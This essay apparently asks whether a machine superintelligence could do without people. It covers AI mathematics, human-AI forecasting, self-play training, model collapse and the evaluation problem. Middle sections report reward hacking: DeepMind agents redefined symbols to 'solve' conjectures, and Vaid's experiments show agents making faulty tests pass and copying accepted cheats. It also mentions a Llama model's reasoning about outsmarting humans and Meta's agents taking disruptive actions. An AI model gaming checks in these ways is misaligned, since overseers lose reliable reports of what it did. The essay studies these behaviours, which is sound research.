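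Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a fairer test, which Genewein and colleagues quote. The test is whether an AI system could come up with general relativity from the information Einstein had in the early 1900s. In the version with a fixed date, the system may learn only what was known in 1911, four years before Einstein finished the theory. By then physicists had special relativity and the idea that gravity is indistinguishable from acceleration, mathematicians had the geometry of curved spaces, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's theory. Hassabis said in 2025 that the systems of the time clearly could not pass, but this was his judgment and not the result of an experiment.

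A system that passed would be strong evidence against the abstraction barrier, at least for theoretical physics. Failure would be harder to interpret, because nearly every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed too. A system might also fail for lack of practice at reasoning, since much less text survives from before 1912 than a modern training set contains. The experimenters would also have to remove every trace of later physics from the training data, including editors' footnotes in old books.

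### The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture

The argument has been partly tested in mathematics. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. According to the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an unreleased internal model produced the manuscripts.

In a unique game, each of many variables must take one of *k* values. Each constraint links two variables in such a way that the value of one determines the value of the other. If some assignment satisfies every constraint, it is easy to find: try a value for one variable, follow the constraints to the others, and start again with another value if they clash. The conjecture is about games in which an assignment can satisfy almost all the constraints. It holds that for any small positive numbers ε and δ, there is a *k* for which this task is NP-hard:

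*decide whether some assignment satisfies at least a share 1 − ε of the constraints, or none satisfies more than a share δ*

A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. As Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) explains it, the problem stays extremely hard even if a poor approximation is good enough. The conjecture matters because it implies that, for a range of other optimisation problems, nobody can do even slightly better than a standard approximation method without solving an NP-hard problem.

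Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist, had worked towards a proof for many years. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) includes the messages she sent Aaronson, her husband, on the evening of the release. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". A code here is a deliberately repetitive way of writing down an answer, which lets a test catch an inconsistent answer by looking at only a few places, even when some of the symbols are wrong. Researchers already had several, including the long code and the short code. She wrote that the one in the proof was neither of these and came from "some crazy recursive construction".

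Earlier AI results had been easier to explain as skilful use of existing tools. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, Sébastien Bubeck, who leads the company's mathematical work, said that the model had not invented anything fundamentally new and had "executed like an amazing mathematician". The mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood thought that people had made little progress because they believed the conjecture was true. Five months later, a specialist described an AI's main idea as alien.

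Genewein and colleagues use the philosopher Margaret Boden's three levels of creativity, which help classify the new code. Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in unfamiliar ways. Exploratory creativity finds new things within an existing way of thinking, such as an unexpected move in Go. Transformative creativity produces a new way of thinking, as quantum theory did. Genewein and colleagues place most of AI's achievements in the first two levels.

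The code in the proof is at least exploratory. It is new, but people had already developed the ideas of a code and of testing one with noise, and a person had posed the question. If it counts as mere recombination because its ingredients were familiar, then most human mathematics is recombination too, and the abstraction barrier would not separate people from machines. Whether the code is transformative depends on what it leads to. Aaronson wrote the day after the release that hardly anyone had understood any of the proofs. Moshkovitz thought a proof with a more natural code might also exist.

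The result therefore counts against the claim that AI can only rearrange constructions people have already made. It is weaker evidence about whether AI could pass Hassabis's test. The AI had an exact statement to prove, and a computer could check the proof, but nobody in 1911 had written down an exact problem that general relativity solved. Einstein had to see that a theory of gravity should be a theory of curved space and time, and a theory of nature also has to agree with experiments.

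Genewein and colleagues think a system may have to form concepts from raw sensor data and test them against the physical world to get past the barrier completely. On this version of the hypothesis, today's models lack the right kind of contact with the world. That is a serious practical obstacle, but machines can have cameras and run experiments, so it gives no reason to think a person is indispensable.

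### Jobs that depend on being human

People may contribute something simply because others know that they are people. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes a 2019 experiment in which participants repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with or exploit a partner, who was either a person or a bot. The experimenters told them, truthfully or falsely, which it was. The bots were better than people at getting participants to cooperate, but this advantage disappeared when participants learned they were dealing with a bot.

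The bots had the skills for the job but did it less well once people knew they were bots. A farmer might likewise accept a hard bargain from a buyer she has known for years and refuse the same terms from software. Art may be similar. Genewein and colleagues observe that the value of a painting or a novel depends on artists, audiences and critics, not on a property that a machine can measure.

These examples show that premise 4 is false if it covers every job. They weaken the conclusion less, because the "virtually all" in the definition of superintelligence allows for a few tasks that people insist a person do. Attitudes may also change, as they did when customers got used to buying from websites. The exceptions would matter more if they included tasks that everything else depended on, such as winning enough trust to operate at all.

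### Taking people out one by one

Even if machines can do each job at the supermarket as well as people, they may not be able to do all the jobs at once. Suppose an agent replaces one of ten buyers. The other nine notice its mistakes and quietly correct them, so the experiment looks like a success. The same thing happens with the second and third agents. By the time the last buyer leaves, nobody is correcting the agents' mistakes. A removal test on all ten buyers at once would have revealed this problem.

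Much of what the buyers know is tacit knowledge, which people can use but can't fully put into words. For example, an experienced buyer may sense from a supplier's tone that a delivery will be late. Such knowledge was very hard to automate when programmers had to write every rule by hand. Machine learning has made it easier, because a model can learn a pattern from examples without anyone stating the rule. But the model can learn only from what somebody has recorded, and buyers don't usually record a supplier's tone on the telephone in the order book.

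The economist Glen Weyl gave an example from Japanese factories in a talk reported by the Harvard Gazette. Under Kaizen, a system introduced after the Second World War, managers gave workers carefully chosen information about the wider production process, and the workers became better at improving their own step. The workers evidently knew things about their work that the managers did not, so a company that had replaced them using the managers' description of the job would have lost those improvements.

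Meta's recent attempt to replace office workers with AI agents went badly. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarises an Ars Technica report on the company's abandoned plan to become "AI-native", which included cutting some teams by 60 per cent. The agents took "large-scale, disruptive actions". This suggests that good results on separate tasks are a poor guide to what happens when agents take over a department. But one company's failure with the agents of that year does not show that replacing office workers is impossible, and the cause may have had nothing to do with tacit knowledge.

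The replacement argument could still work without premise 3, because nobody has to convert an existing company job by job. Factories gained little when they first replaced a large steam engine with a large electric motor. The great improvements came when engineers laid out new factories around many small motors. Similarly, an organisation designed for machines from the start might record everything that a human company leaves in people's heads. But its founders would have to discover what needs recording, and they might need those people's help for some time to do so.

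Weyl's main objection would apply to such a company too. He argues that separating digital systems from people makes the systems dangerous, because they lose the feedback they need "to maintain homeostasis", meaning to stay stable, as a body keeps its temperature steady. He adds that they become less useful, since they are no longer part of how people work and produce things.

Whether this is right depends on what kind of feedback a system needs. A thermostat keeps a room's temperature stable using a thermometer, and an AI mathematician can correct its errors with a proof checker. A supermarket without staff would still learn from its sales that people had stopped buying a certain yoghurt. Weyl counts a system as intelligent when it monitors its own functioning and responds to information by an internal logic, and a machine could do both. But the supermarket could not learn from sales figures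 that customers found its new layout humiliating and came only because the nearest competitor had closed. People are the only original source of information about what they want or will tolerate. Weyl's argument therefore supports keeping people to set goals and provide this information better than it supports the claim that machines can't think without them.

### Evidence from people and AI working together

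If people add something that machines lack, people and machines together should do better than machines alone. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together.

On average, people and AI working together did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The losses came mainly in tasks where people had to make a decision, while tasks that involved creating something looked more promising. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, adding people tended to make the result worse, perhaps because they overruled it when it was right.

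This meta-analysis covers older systems, but the pattern suggests that human help could become a hindrance as machines improve. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), which tested models from 2025, fits that pattern. It describes a tournament in which people and 20 language models judged new business ventures before anyone knew how they would turn out. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best single forecaster. Combining its predictions with those of the best human expert gave a correlation of 0.67 with the actual results, lower than the model achieved alone. Every larger combination tested also did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

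The study combined predictions that the expert and the model had already made separately, so it does not rule out that people who discuss a venture with a model might notice things that neither would have seen alone. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, mentions a preregistered experiment in which an AI assistant improved people's forecasts even when its instructions made it overconfident. However, that experiment compared assisted people with unaided people, and the question for a pure machine superintelligence is whether people improve on the AI. Yasseri and colleagues conclude that people and machines do not complement each other automatically, and that success depends on how they divide the work and when they rely on each other.

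The near-tie on Metaculus does not settle the same question, because Wilson compared the professionals with the bots and did not measure a mixed team. Two equally accurate forecasters may make the same mistakes or different ones, and only different mistakes can cancel out when their forecasts are combined. Suppose that two events both happen, and that the professionals had given them probabilities of 90 and 50 per cent, while the bots had given 50 and 90 per cent. If the error is the squared distance from the truth, each side has an average error of (0.1² + 0.5²) ÷ 2, or 0.13. Averaging their forecasts gives 70 per cent for both events and an error of 0.3², or 0.09, which is almost a third lower. If the bots had given the same probabilities as the professionals, the two sides would also have tied, but averaging their forecasts would not have reduced the error.

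*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) gives the general rule for squared errors:

*error of the average forecast = average error of the members − diversity of their forecasts*

In the example, each forecast is 0.2 away from the average, so the diversity is 0.2², or 0.04, and 0.13 − 0.04 = 0.09. By the same rule, if two forecasters' errors are unrelated, an equal average of their forecasts beats the stronger forecaster as long as the weaker one's squared error is less than three times the stronger one's. So including people could still improve the forecasts for a while after the bots had overtaken them. Once the gap became too wide, as it apparently had in the venture tournament, including people in an equal average would make the forecasts worse.

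Different models can also make different mistakes. The most accurate set of five forecasts in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* came from four different models, so adding models from other companies may provide part of what people now add. But *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) reports that the forecasts of the most advanced models can be highly correlated. Their developers train them on much of the same text, while a human expert who has spent thirty years visiting dairies has learned from those visits.

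### Speed, copying and shared memory

Premise 5 relies on the ways in which digital systems differ from people. Genewein and colleagues list six advantages, all of which grow as computers improve:

- **Input and output.** A model can read several books in seconds.
- **Thinking speed.** More computing power lets it take more steps in the same time, or follow many lines of thought at once.
- **Memory.** It can keep far more in mind than a person, and today's models have already memorised large parts of the internet.
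- **Moving between machines.** A program can transfer to a better computer, so it need not wear out with its hardware.
- **Exact copying.** Its owners can start, stop and restart copies of a trained agent as needed.
- **Shared experience.** What one copy learns can pass directly to the others.

A buyer at the supermarket takes decades to learn about dairy farms, and the chain loses her knowledge when she retires. If an AI agent had the same knowledge, the chain could have a thousand copies of it working as buyers the next morning, and each could learn overnight from what all the others had seen. An AI chief executive could also talk to every member of staff individually. Companies run by people need layers of managers partly because no director has time to do that.

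These advantages are real, but they do not all lead to better thinking. Genewein and colleagues cite the computer scientist Neil Lawrence's argument that people benefit from communicating slowly. Because people can take in and pass on so little information, they have to form deep models of the world and compress what they know into good abstractions. A machine that can transmit everything may never need to do this. Models learn many of our abstractions from human text, but nobody knows whether this makes up for the lack of pressure to form new ones.

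Copying has a limit that statistics can make precise. Suppose that *n* copies of an agent each estimate something with an average squared error of σ², and that the errors of any two copies have a correlation of ρ. The squared error of their average is then

*σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n)*

If ρ is 0.8, ten copies have 82 per cent of the error of a single copy, and a million copies have 80 per cent, so nearly all the benefit comes from the first few. The survey of forecasting agents mentions a result in which discussion improved accuracy among different models but not among copies of one model. Adding forecasters to a team can also reduce its accuracy if the new ones are worse. In the summer Metaculus tournament, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, while a team of the best ten scored −0.26.

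Sharing memory can make agents' errors more alike. Hemmatian and colleagues describe experiments in which people's separate estimates gave a good average until they saw each other's answers. Their opinions then converged, their collective error rose and they became overconfident. Agents that share everything always see each other's answers. Letting them work separately first and pool their findings later may remedy this, and it has helped human groups. OpenAI's staff did much the same with the groups of agents in the Navier–Stokes project, although people decided when to share.

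The arithmetic changes when a machine can recognise a correct answer, because one success among thousands of failures is then enough, even if the average attempt is poor. If each attempt at a proof has one chance in a thousand of succeeding and the attempts are independent, 10,000 copies have a 99.995 per cent chance of finding a proof. Copies that share a blind spot will do worse, but the calculation helps to explain why large numbers of agents have achieved so much in mathematics, where a proof checker can pick out the one attempt that works. By contrast, 10,000 agents can produce 10,000 plausible strategies for a company, but somebody or something still has to judge which of them is good.

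## Learning without human data or human judges

During training, a model needs examples to learn from and judgments of its answers. Traditionally, writers have supplied the examples and paid raters have supplied the judgments. A system that has to keep improving without people needs other sources of both.

Developers have their own reasons to look for substitutes for human data and judges. Genewein and colleagues point out that models are growing faster than the supply of new human text worth learning from, and that a system that already outperforms people would learn little from their answers. By their account, training on artificial tasks and carefully selected data has begun in the past year to use more computing power than the original training on general text. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (Weston and Foerster, 2025) describes machine-made data and AI judges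 as standard building blocks of the leading models.

### AlphaZero's loop

The best-known program to learn without human examples or judges is AlphaZero, which plays chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules of each game and no human games to study. Its neural network looks at a position and returns a probability *p* for each legal move, which serves as a first guess at what to play, and a number *v* between −1 and 1, which estimates how the game will end. The network starts with random settings, so at first both are worthless. The program improves them by repeating four steps:

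1. **Play.** It plays a game against itself, using the current network for both sides.
2. **Search.** Before each move, it simulates many continuations, favouring moves that look good to the network and moves that it has rarely tried. The share of simulations that went through each move gives a second set of probabilities, *π*. These are usually better than the first guess, because they reflect what happened several moves later.
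3. **Score.** At the end of the game, the rules give the result *z*, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
4. **Train.** It adjusts the network to bring *v* closer to *z* and *p* closer to *π*, and uses the improved network in the next games.

In the last step, the program minimises

*(z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²*

The first term is large when the network misjudges the result. The second is smallest when the first guess matches the outcome of the search. The third keeps the network's settings, *θ*, from becoming extreme.

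Suppose the network gives a knight move a probability of 10 per cent, but the search finds that the move wins a rook and spends 70 per cent of its simulations on it. Training then moves the network's probability from 10 per cent towards 70. The next time a similar position comes up, the network gives the knight move a high probability from the start, so the search can use its time to look further ahead. The network can keep learning from the search because the search chooses slightly better moves than the network does alone.

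AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the 2016 champion chess engine, after four hours of training, although DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games. In a 100-game match, the fully trained program won 28 games and drew the rest. It examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. It also discovered the twelve most popular human openings on its own.

Chess suits this method unusually well. The program can simulate any move exactly with very little computation, the rules determine who has won, and the opponent is always about as strong as the learner. A supermarket can't run through a million years of trading to find the best shop layout. Genewein and colleagues suggest that language models can still use a similar loop, in which a model uses extra computing power to improve its answer to a question and its successor trains on that answer. Without the rules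 of a game, however, something else has to confirm that the answer is better.

### Verifiable rewards and Absolute Zero

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it try things and rewarding what works. A verifiable reward is one that an automatic check computes, such as a proof checker or a software test, so that nobody has to give an opinion. In the usual arrangement, people prepare questions with known answers. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer *y*, and a program compares *y* with the correct answer *a*. The reward *r* is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Training adjusts the model to

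*maximise the average of r(y, a) over all the questions and the model's attempts at them*

A model that attempts 17 × 24 eight times might get the correct answer, 408, three times. Training makes the reasoning in those three attempts more likely and the reasoning in the other five less likely. Since nobody shows the model how to multiply, it may find a method that its developers would not have chosen. But people still supply the questions and the answers.

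*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) removed those too. One language model sets itself programming exercises and then solves them. Each exercise involves a program, an input and an output. The model must predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or reconstruct the program from several pairs of inputs and outputs. Python runs the programs to provide the correct answers. Before accepting an exercise, the system runs its program twice to check that it works and gives the same result both times.

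The model earns rewards in both roles. The proposer's reward depends on *s*, the share of the model's own attempts at the exercise that succeed:

*solver's reward = 1 if the answer is correct, 0 if it is not*

*proposer's reward = 1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1*

If the model solves an exercise in two of eight attempts, *s* is 0.25 and the proposer earns 0.75, compared with 0.25 for an exercise solved six times. The proposer earns nothing for an exercise that the model always or never solves, because there is nothing to learn from it. The formula gives the highest reward, 0.875, to an exercise that the model solves just once in eight attempts, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. In the final scoring, a wrong answer also loses half a point and a badly formatted one loses a full point.

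The researchers applied the method to a version of Alibaba's Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. Its average score rose from 56.6 to 61.6 on coding tests and from 23.9 to 39.1 on mathematics tests, although the method trained it only on programming. Its combined score of 50.4 was 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model trained on questions that people had selected. Several models trained on such questions did better in mathematics, and the best scored 45.8.

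Larger models gained more, with improvements of 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. A Llama model from Meta, which started out weaker, gained only 3.2 points, less than it gained from training on human questions.

This suggests that the method depends heavily on what a model already knows, which these models had learned from human writing and code. In a further experiment, the researchers trained the model only to solve exercises, not to propose them. Its score fell by just 1.4 points, so it could apparently write useful exercises from the start. People had also written Python, the instructions that ask for exercises, and one trivial starter program, though the researchers thought the model could have managed without the starter program. The "zero" in the method's name therefore applies only to the final stage of training.

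Zhao and colleagues thought the method still needed supervision. In one chain of reasoning, the Llama model wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". A single strange sentence is poor evidence of an intention, but rewarding correct output does not train a model to avoid such sentences.

### Training on generated data

Absolute Zero improved models with exercises the models had written themselves. Well-known research seems to predict the opposite. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) found that models deteriorate when each generation learns from the output of the one before, which the paper calls model collapse.

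The basic argument requires only that every training set is finite. Suppose one sentence in a thousand in the original text mentions badgers, and a model writes 1,000 sentences from which its successor will learn. Even if the model reproduces the original proportions perfectly, the chance that none of its sentences mentions a badger is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If that happens, the successor never learns about badgers, and neither does any later model in the line. Rare things disappear first, and eventually the models produce much the same thing every time. Imperfect learning also adds errors, which later models inherit.

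Shumailov and colleagues tested this on a small language model with 125 million parameters. Later generations became worse at predicting real text and wrote things that the first model would never have written. The fifth generation continued a passage about medieval church towers with a remark about something translated into more than 100 languages. But when the researchers kept a random tenth of the original data in every round, performance fell only slightly.

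In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) thought it unrealistic to assume that developers would discard old data when training new models. They trained successive generations of small language models on short children's stories. The models got steadily worse when each generation's stories replaced the earlier ones, but later models did as well as the first or better when the new stories were added to the old. With image models, keeping the old data slowed the decline but didn't stop it completely.

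Their mathematics, for a simple type of model that fits a straight-line relationship, explains the difference. If each generation replaces the data, it adds about the same amount of error as the last, so the total grows without limit. If the data accumulate, the *i*-th generation adds an error in proportion to 1/*i*², because its contribution is diluted by everything that came before. The sum

*1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …*

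never exceeds 1.65, however many generations follow. A larger quantity of purely generated data isn't enough. In that case the errors shrink only as 1/*i*, and their sum still grows without limit, though slowly.

The original data don't have to come directly from people. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the children's stories used in these experiments. The key was to keep training the models on a fixed and reasonably good source.

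Keeping old data only prevents decline. A route to superintelligence needs improvement, which selecting the best of the new data could provide. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, trained a model to calculate certain properties of matrices (grids of numbers). It could produce good answers much more often than it could identify them. Its first answer was accurate to within 1 per cent in 20.2 per cent of cases. When it produced 50 candidate answers, at least one was that accurate in 60.4 per cent of cases, but the one it was most confident in was that accurate in only 19.2 per cent.

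Feng and colleagues also worked out how good a filter has to be. Their result is for questions with two possible answers and an unlimited supply of generated data. If the filter keeps a share *φ* of the correct examples and a share *ψ* of the wrong ones, training succeeds as long as the share of wrong examples before filtering is below

*1 ÷ (1 + ψ/φ)*

If a filter keeps 90 per cent of the correct examples and 30 per cent of the wrong ones, the limit on the source's error rate is 1 ÷ (1 + 1/3), or 75 per cent. The model can therefore learn the right answers from a source that is wrong 70 per cent of the time, because most of the examples that pass the filter are correct. Above the limit, most of them are wrong, and the model learns the opposite of the truth.

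Later research has mostly examined when these remedies work. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still calls collapse inevitable for models that train only on generated data. But *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) proves that, in the settings it analyses, a model can learn entirely from another model's output without collapsing if the information ultimately comes from stable sources. Some of the disagreement is about what "model collapse" means, since *Position* (2025) counted eight definitions in the literature, some of which conflict.

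Both remedies can fail. According to *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026), a small fixed share of real data may be too little, and nobody has established precisely how much is enough. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) shows that a filter based on a narrow set of data removes the variety that later generations of models need. But good filtering can do more than prevent damage. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which a checked selection of generated data was, in some settings, better for training than the full human-written set.

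*When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) reports the most discouraging result for machines that train themselves. Four code-writing models were retrained on their own programs for five rounds, with no filter, with simple outside checks, or with the model scoring its own work. All of them ended up worse than they started. One Qwen model fell from solving 37 per cent of the problems in a standard test to 4 per cent without a filter, 10 per cent when it learned only from programs that compiled, and 12 per cent when it chose the programs itself. On another test, keeping only programs that compiled worked better than letting the model choose.

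Self-review failed most clearly when a model's ratings of its own programs rose while fewer of the programs were correct. Song and colleagues prove that self-review has no effect once a model gives all its likely outputs the same score.

The outside checks were also very weak. They tested whether a program compiled, or whether it was long enough and not too repetitive, and a program can pass all of these and still do the wrong thing. In Absolute Zero, Python compared each answer with the correct result. The two projects used different training methods, so the checks may not account for the whole difference. Still, the difference is what one would expect if generated data are useful only when something tests whether they are right.

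### The evaluation problem

Such tests exist for only some of the work a superintelligence would have to do. The evaluation problem is that general ability and good behaviour are hard to judge once a system is more capable than its human judges.

Proofs are the easiest case, because mathematicians have reduced correctness to rules that each step must follow. A checker can confirm a proof that neither it nor its users could have found. Code is almost as easy, since a computer can run it, but a test covers only the inputs that somebody thought of.

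Suppose an AI system proposes a new way to divide money between schools. The effects may take fifteen years to appear, and nobody can rerun those years under the old rules. Even with perfect information, people would disagree about whether higher average marks make up for a wider gap between rich and poor districts. The only standard for people's taste is their own reactions. Safety is difficult to test because calling a system safe means claiming that it won't do harm even in situations nobody has foreseen, which tests can't include.

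General ability is also hard to measure. Genewein and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to design a finite set of tests that measures general superhuman intelligence and not just performance on separate tasks. Comparing a machine's answers with human answers stops being useful once the machine's are better, and human judges can't work fast enough to guide a process that produces millions of answers.

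Weak checks become more dangerous as the search for high scores becomes more powerful. If one wrong answer in 10,000 slips past a check, a single wrong answer will almost certainly be caught. But 10,000 independent wrong answers have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one that passes, and 50,000 have a more than 99 per cent chance. Training then rewards whatever produced the answer that passed, and makes it more common. Using a large number of agents therefore makes it more likely that they will find a flaw in the checker, as well as a proof.

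This can happen even in formal mathematics. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents that found a way to change the meaning of symbols in a conjecture, so that an unproved statement became trivially true. The group soon "solved" all 34 of its remaining problems.

### Vaid's experiments on cheating

Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in how work is graded. In November 2026, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reported 17 preregistered experiments on how this cheating spreads. The experiments involved 20,111 AI agents, counting an agent again for each round it took part in. Most of the agents used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, and some experiments repeated the main conditions with other models.

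The agents worked on programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so a correct program would fail it. Agents had instructions not to tamper with the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, usually by writing code that returned the wrong answer. In the team experiments, agents could also read a record of their teammates' code, usually labeled "accepted" or "rejected".

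| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from others; the agent worked alone | 7% |
| An empty team record, with a note on how acceptance worked | 33% |
| Only honest work in the record | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, and nearly always rejected | 34% |
| At least one cheating neighbour, in a network of 256 agents | 44% |
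| No cheating neighbour, in the same networks | 2% |

The difference between the first two rows came largely from one sentence in the instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid gave single agents this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Only 4 of 68 did when Vaid removed it from the instructions for teams with an empty record. The sentence was true and gave no permission to cheat, but many agents evidently treated passing the visible tests as the real goal.

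An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. A notice that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 per cent. Agents may take acceptance as permission, or they may copy cheats because the record shows them a method that works. The experiments support both explanations, since the label made a large difference but many agents copied even cheats labelled "rejected".

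Cheating also carried over to new work. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70 per cent of agents cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, even though they could not see anyone else's work. Among agents that had started with an empty record, 32 per cent did. Most of the difference disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

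One model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Contagion is therefore not inevitable among AI agents, although Vaid notes that an earlier Claude model copied cheats readily in another study.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a flawed test, so the percentages can't be applied directly to agents working in a company. The models were also already trained and learned nothing permanent from the experiments. As Vaid says, it is an open question whether accepted cheats would do lasting damage if they entered the training data of later models. This matters a great deal for any system that trains on its own accepted work, because the next generation would learn from whatever was accepted.

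### AI judges and automatic benchmarks

AI judges can read as fast as other models write, and can assess things that no simple program can, such as whether an explanation is clear. But a judge that tends to miss the same mistakes as the writer may approve them, as in the self-review experiments. A stronger judge doesn't necessarily help. Feng and colleagues found that when Llama-2 wrote news summaries, Llama-2 selected better training examples from them than the newer Llama-3 did.

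Song and colleagues give a condition under which an AI judge is good enough. Suppose its chance of accepting any answer never differs by more than *ε* from that of a reliable outside judge, and the outside judge would accept at least a share *z* of the model's answers to each question. As long as *ε* is smaller than *z*, the two sets of training data that the judges select differ by at most

*2ε ÷ z*

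on a scale where 0 means identical and 2 means completely different. With an *ε* of 0.02 and a *z* of one half, the limit is 0.08. If the questions are so hard that only one answer in twenty is acceptable, the limit is 0.8, ten times as high. Small errors by the judge therefore matter most on difficult questions, which are the ones a system on its way to superintelligence would mainly be working on.

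The result also suggests that people might not have to mark every answer if they can test the AI judge on a sample and correct it when it drifts. This works only while people can tell which answers are good. A sample may also miss rare kinds of bad answer that the judge lets through, and a strong search for high scores will tend to find those answers.

AI systems can also watch each other for misconduct. Genewein and colleagues report that some agents in the DeepMind case pointed out the cheating to their peers, tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott, but they could not punish the cheats or call in the experimenters. Vaid's results suggest that the timing of a warning also matters. When an honest agent warned its team about the faulty test, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the cheat in the record had no label, but 82 per cent did if it was already recorded as accepted.

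A different reply is to let machines create the tests. Genewein and colleagues mention contests between systems and loops in which one system sets problems for another. Absolute Zero runs such a loop within a single model. These tests can get harder as the systems improve, without people having to write new ones. But a machine that sets its own tests may drift towards problems that are easy to generate and mark. The contests could continue forever without including a problem like how to divide money between schools.

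Genewein and colleagues also consider open-ended goals, such as general scientific progress, where a system could hardly fake success for long. But success is rare and slow to appear, so the system would learn very little about which of its many decisions were right. They regard safety as unsolved under both approaches.

Weston and Foerster argue that researchers and AI working together will reach superintelligence sooner and more safely than machines improving themselves alone, because people and AI have different strengths and people can notice when the goal is wrong. They offer no measurements to show that collaboration would be faster. Their claim about speed will weaken if AI comes to match researchers at every part of the work, but their point about goals doesn't depend on who is better at research.

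### What training still needs from people

The need for people varies widely between tasks. The table assumes that developers start with a model already trained on human text, except for board games, which don't require one.

| Type of task | New human examples | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Board games | None | None; the rules decide |
| Formal mathematics | None for practice | None for the proof; someone may have to confirm that the formal statement means what was intended |
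| Programming | None for exercises with definite answers | People, where the tests leave out something that users want |
| Forecasting and experimental science | None in principle, but a supply of new observations | None for results that events or instruments settle, though the answers may come slowly |
| Writing, design and other matters of taste | People's current reactions | People, or AI judges that people keep correcting |
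| Public policy and safety | Information about what people want and how they are affected | People, for the choice of aims and for harms that no test anticipates |

In the first four rows, people are still needed mostly to make sure that the check measures the right thing. They could do this occasionally, and a machine might learn to do much of it. In the last two rows, people are harder to replace because the standard depends on what they want.

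How much this limits machines depends on whether skills learned from checkable tasks carry over to tasks that can't be checked. Programming exercises raised Absolute Zero's mathematics scores by 15 points, so some skills do carry over. But answers to mathematics tests can be checked too, and a model that has become better at reasoning may still lack the information to predict which school policy people would accept.

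## Whether AI research can run without researchers, and how soon

Machines are still worse than people at many jobs, and some skills are hard to train because nobody can check the answers automatically. If people have to solve these problems one by one, a pure machine superintelligence could be decades away. The main argument that it is much nearer is that AI systems may soon do the research that produces better AI systems, which would then do more of that research. This process is called recursive self-improvement.

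Here, the first machine only has to be good at AI research, whereas in Good's argument it had to be good at every intellectual activity. Other abilities can follow if the research succeeds.

AI research is also a promising job to automate. Much of it is programming, and many experiments produce a number, such as a score for how well a new model predicts text it has never seen. These numbers can serve as verifiable rewards, although the evaluation problem remains for everything they don't measure.

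Weston and Foerster classify self-improving AI systems by which parts of themselves they change: their parameters, training data, objective, architecture or the rest of their code. Ordinary training changes only the parameters. Absolute Zero also changed its training data, because it wrote its own exercises. In recursive self-improvement, the system changes all five. Weston and Foerster still described this as theoretical in 2025.

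### Who does AI research today

AI has advanced furthest in writing code. Anthropic has reported an eightfold increase in the code its staff merge into the company's shared programs. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, warned that this is hard to translate into research productivity. Thomas Kwa gave some possible reasons in a note for METR (2026). AI may use more than twice as many lines to do the same thing. It may also write code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand, worth perhaps 5 to 20 per cent as much as ordinary code. And some researchers may produce code with AI just because it is fun.

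AI can write code that works but that people don't want. In a March 2026 test reported in METR's *Notes*, a collection of short research updates, the maintainers of software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed the automatic tests.

AI agents are also completing longer tasks on their own. According to OpenAI figures cited in Huxiu's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), agents independently completed 23 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 46 per cent in October.

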